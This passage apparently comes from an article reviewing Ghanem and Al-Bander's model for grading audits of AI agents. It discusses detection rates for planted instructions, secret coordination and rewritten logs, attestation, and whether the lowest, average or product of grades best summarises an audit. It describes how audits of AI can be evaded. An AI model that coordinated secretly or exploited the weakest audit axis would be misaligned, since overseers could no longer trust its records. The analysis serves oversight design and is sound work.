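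It also depends heavily on the assumption that shared weaknesses cause only 5% of misses when the components differ as much as possible. Ghanem and Al-Bander took the 5% from the range that engineers expect for diverse electronic safety equipment. For planted instructions and secret coordination, they also tried 46%, which they derived from a study in which nine AI judges were worth only about two independent ones. The 77.3% then fell to 45.8%. The 5.9% ranged from 2.0% to 15.7% as they varied the assumptions behind it.

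The model also leaves out false alarms and anything a human auditor finds without the AI. It is more useful for comparing kinds of audit than for predicting how many faults a real audit would catch.

Whether an audit can detect an operator who rewrites the log depends only on the evidence. The regulator's auditor has the highest grade for both control and components, but it finds no rewritten logs, whatever percentages are chosen, because the operator is assumed to be able to alter the provider's logs without leaving a trace. The external firm with the same model family does far better because its log is witnessed.

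Detecting a rewritten log doesn't require hardware either. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that none of the four faults in their model needs the top evidence grade. If the model adds a fifth fault, in which someone fabricates a record before it enters the log, no audit can detect that fault without top-grade evidence.

In the disputed payment, attestation could stop the manufacturer's administrator from logging an email that the harness never received. It would not stop an employee from sending the harness a real email with a forged PDF, because the log entry for that email would be accurate.

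### Testing the weakest-link rule

To test the weakest-link rule, Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the overall grade with the model's results for all 64 combinations of grades. For each combination, they took the fault that the audit was least likely to catch, since a cheat could choose it. They put both scores on the same scale and compared five ways of combining the grades, including these three:

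| Rule | Makes the audit look better than it is | Makes it look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 26.6% of combinations | 23.4% |
| Average of the grades | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Product of the grades | 15.6% | 34.4% |

This is a good argument against averaging, but not strong evidence for using the lowest grade. Multiplying the grades overrates audits less often than taking the lowest does, and ranks them slightly better by their worst case. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest grade partly because it is easy to read and shows which axis is weakest. They also argue that a cheat needs only one weakness to exploit.

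They concede that this argument works only if a given grade means about the same on every axis, which nobody has established. In their model, an internal team with different components and attested records has the same overall grade, 1, as the regulator's auditor with the provider's logs. But the team has at least a 51.6% chance of catching each of the four kinds of fault, while the auditor has no chance of catching two of them.

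The internal team also fails the minimum that Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest for high-risk systems, which is grade 2 on every axis. An audit that just meets this minimum does worse in the model, with a 45.8% chance of catching the fault that is hardest for it to detect. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat the minimums as placeholders until someone plants known faults in real agents and measures how many each kind of audit finds.

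An insurer using the protocol now would do better to ask for all three grades than to rely on the lowest. It would also have to ask separately what the records cover and whether the rules were sensible, because the protocol grades neither. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance".
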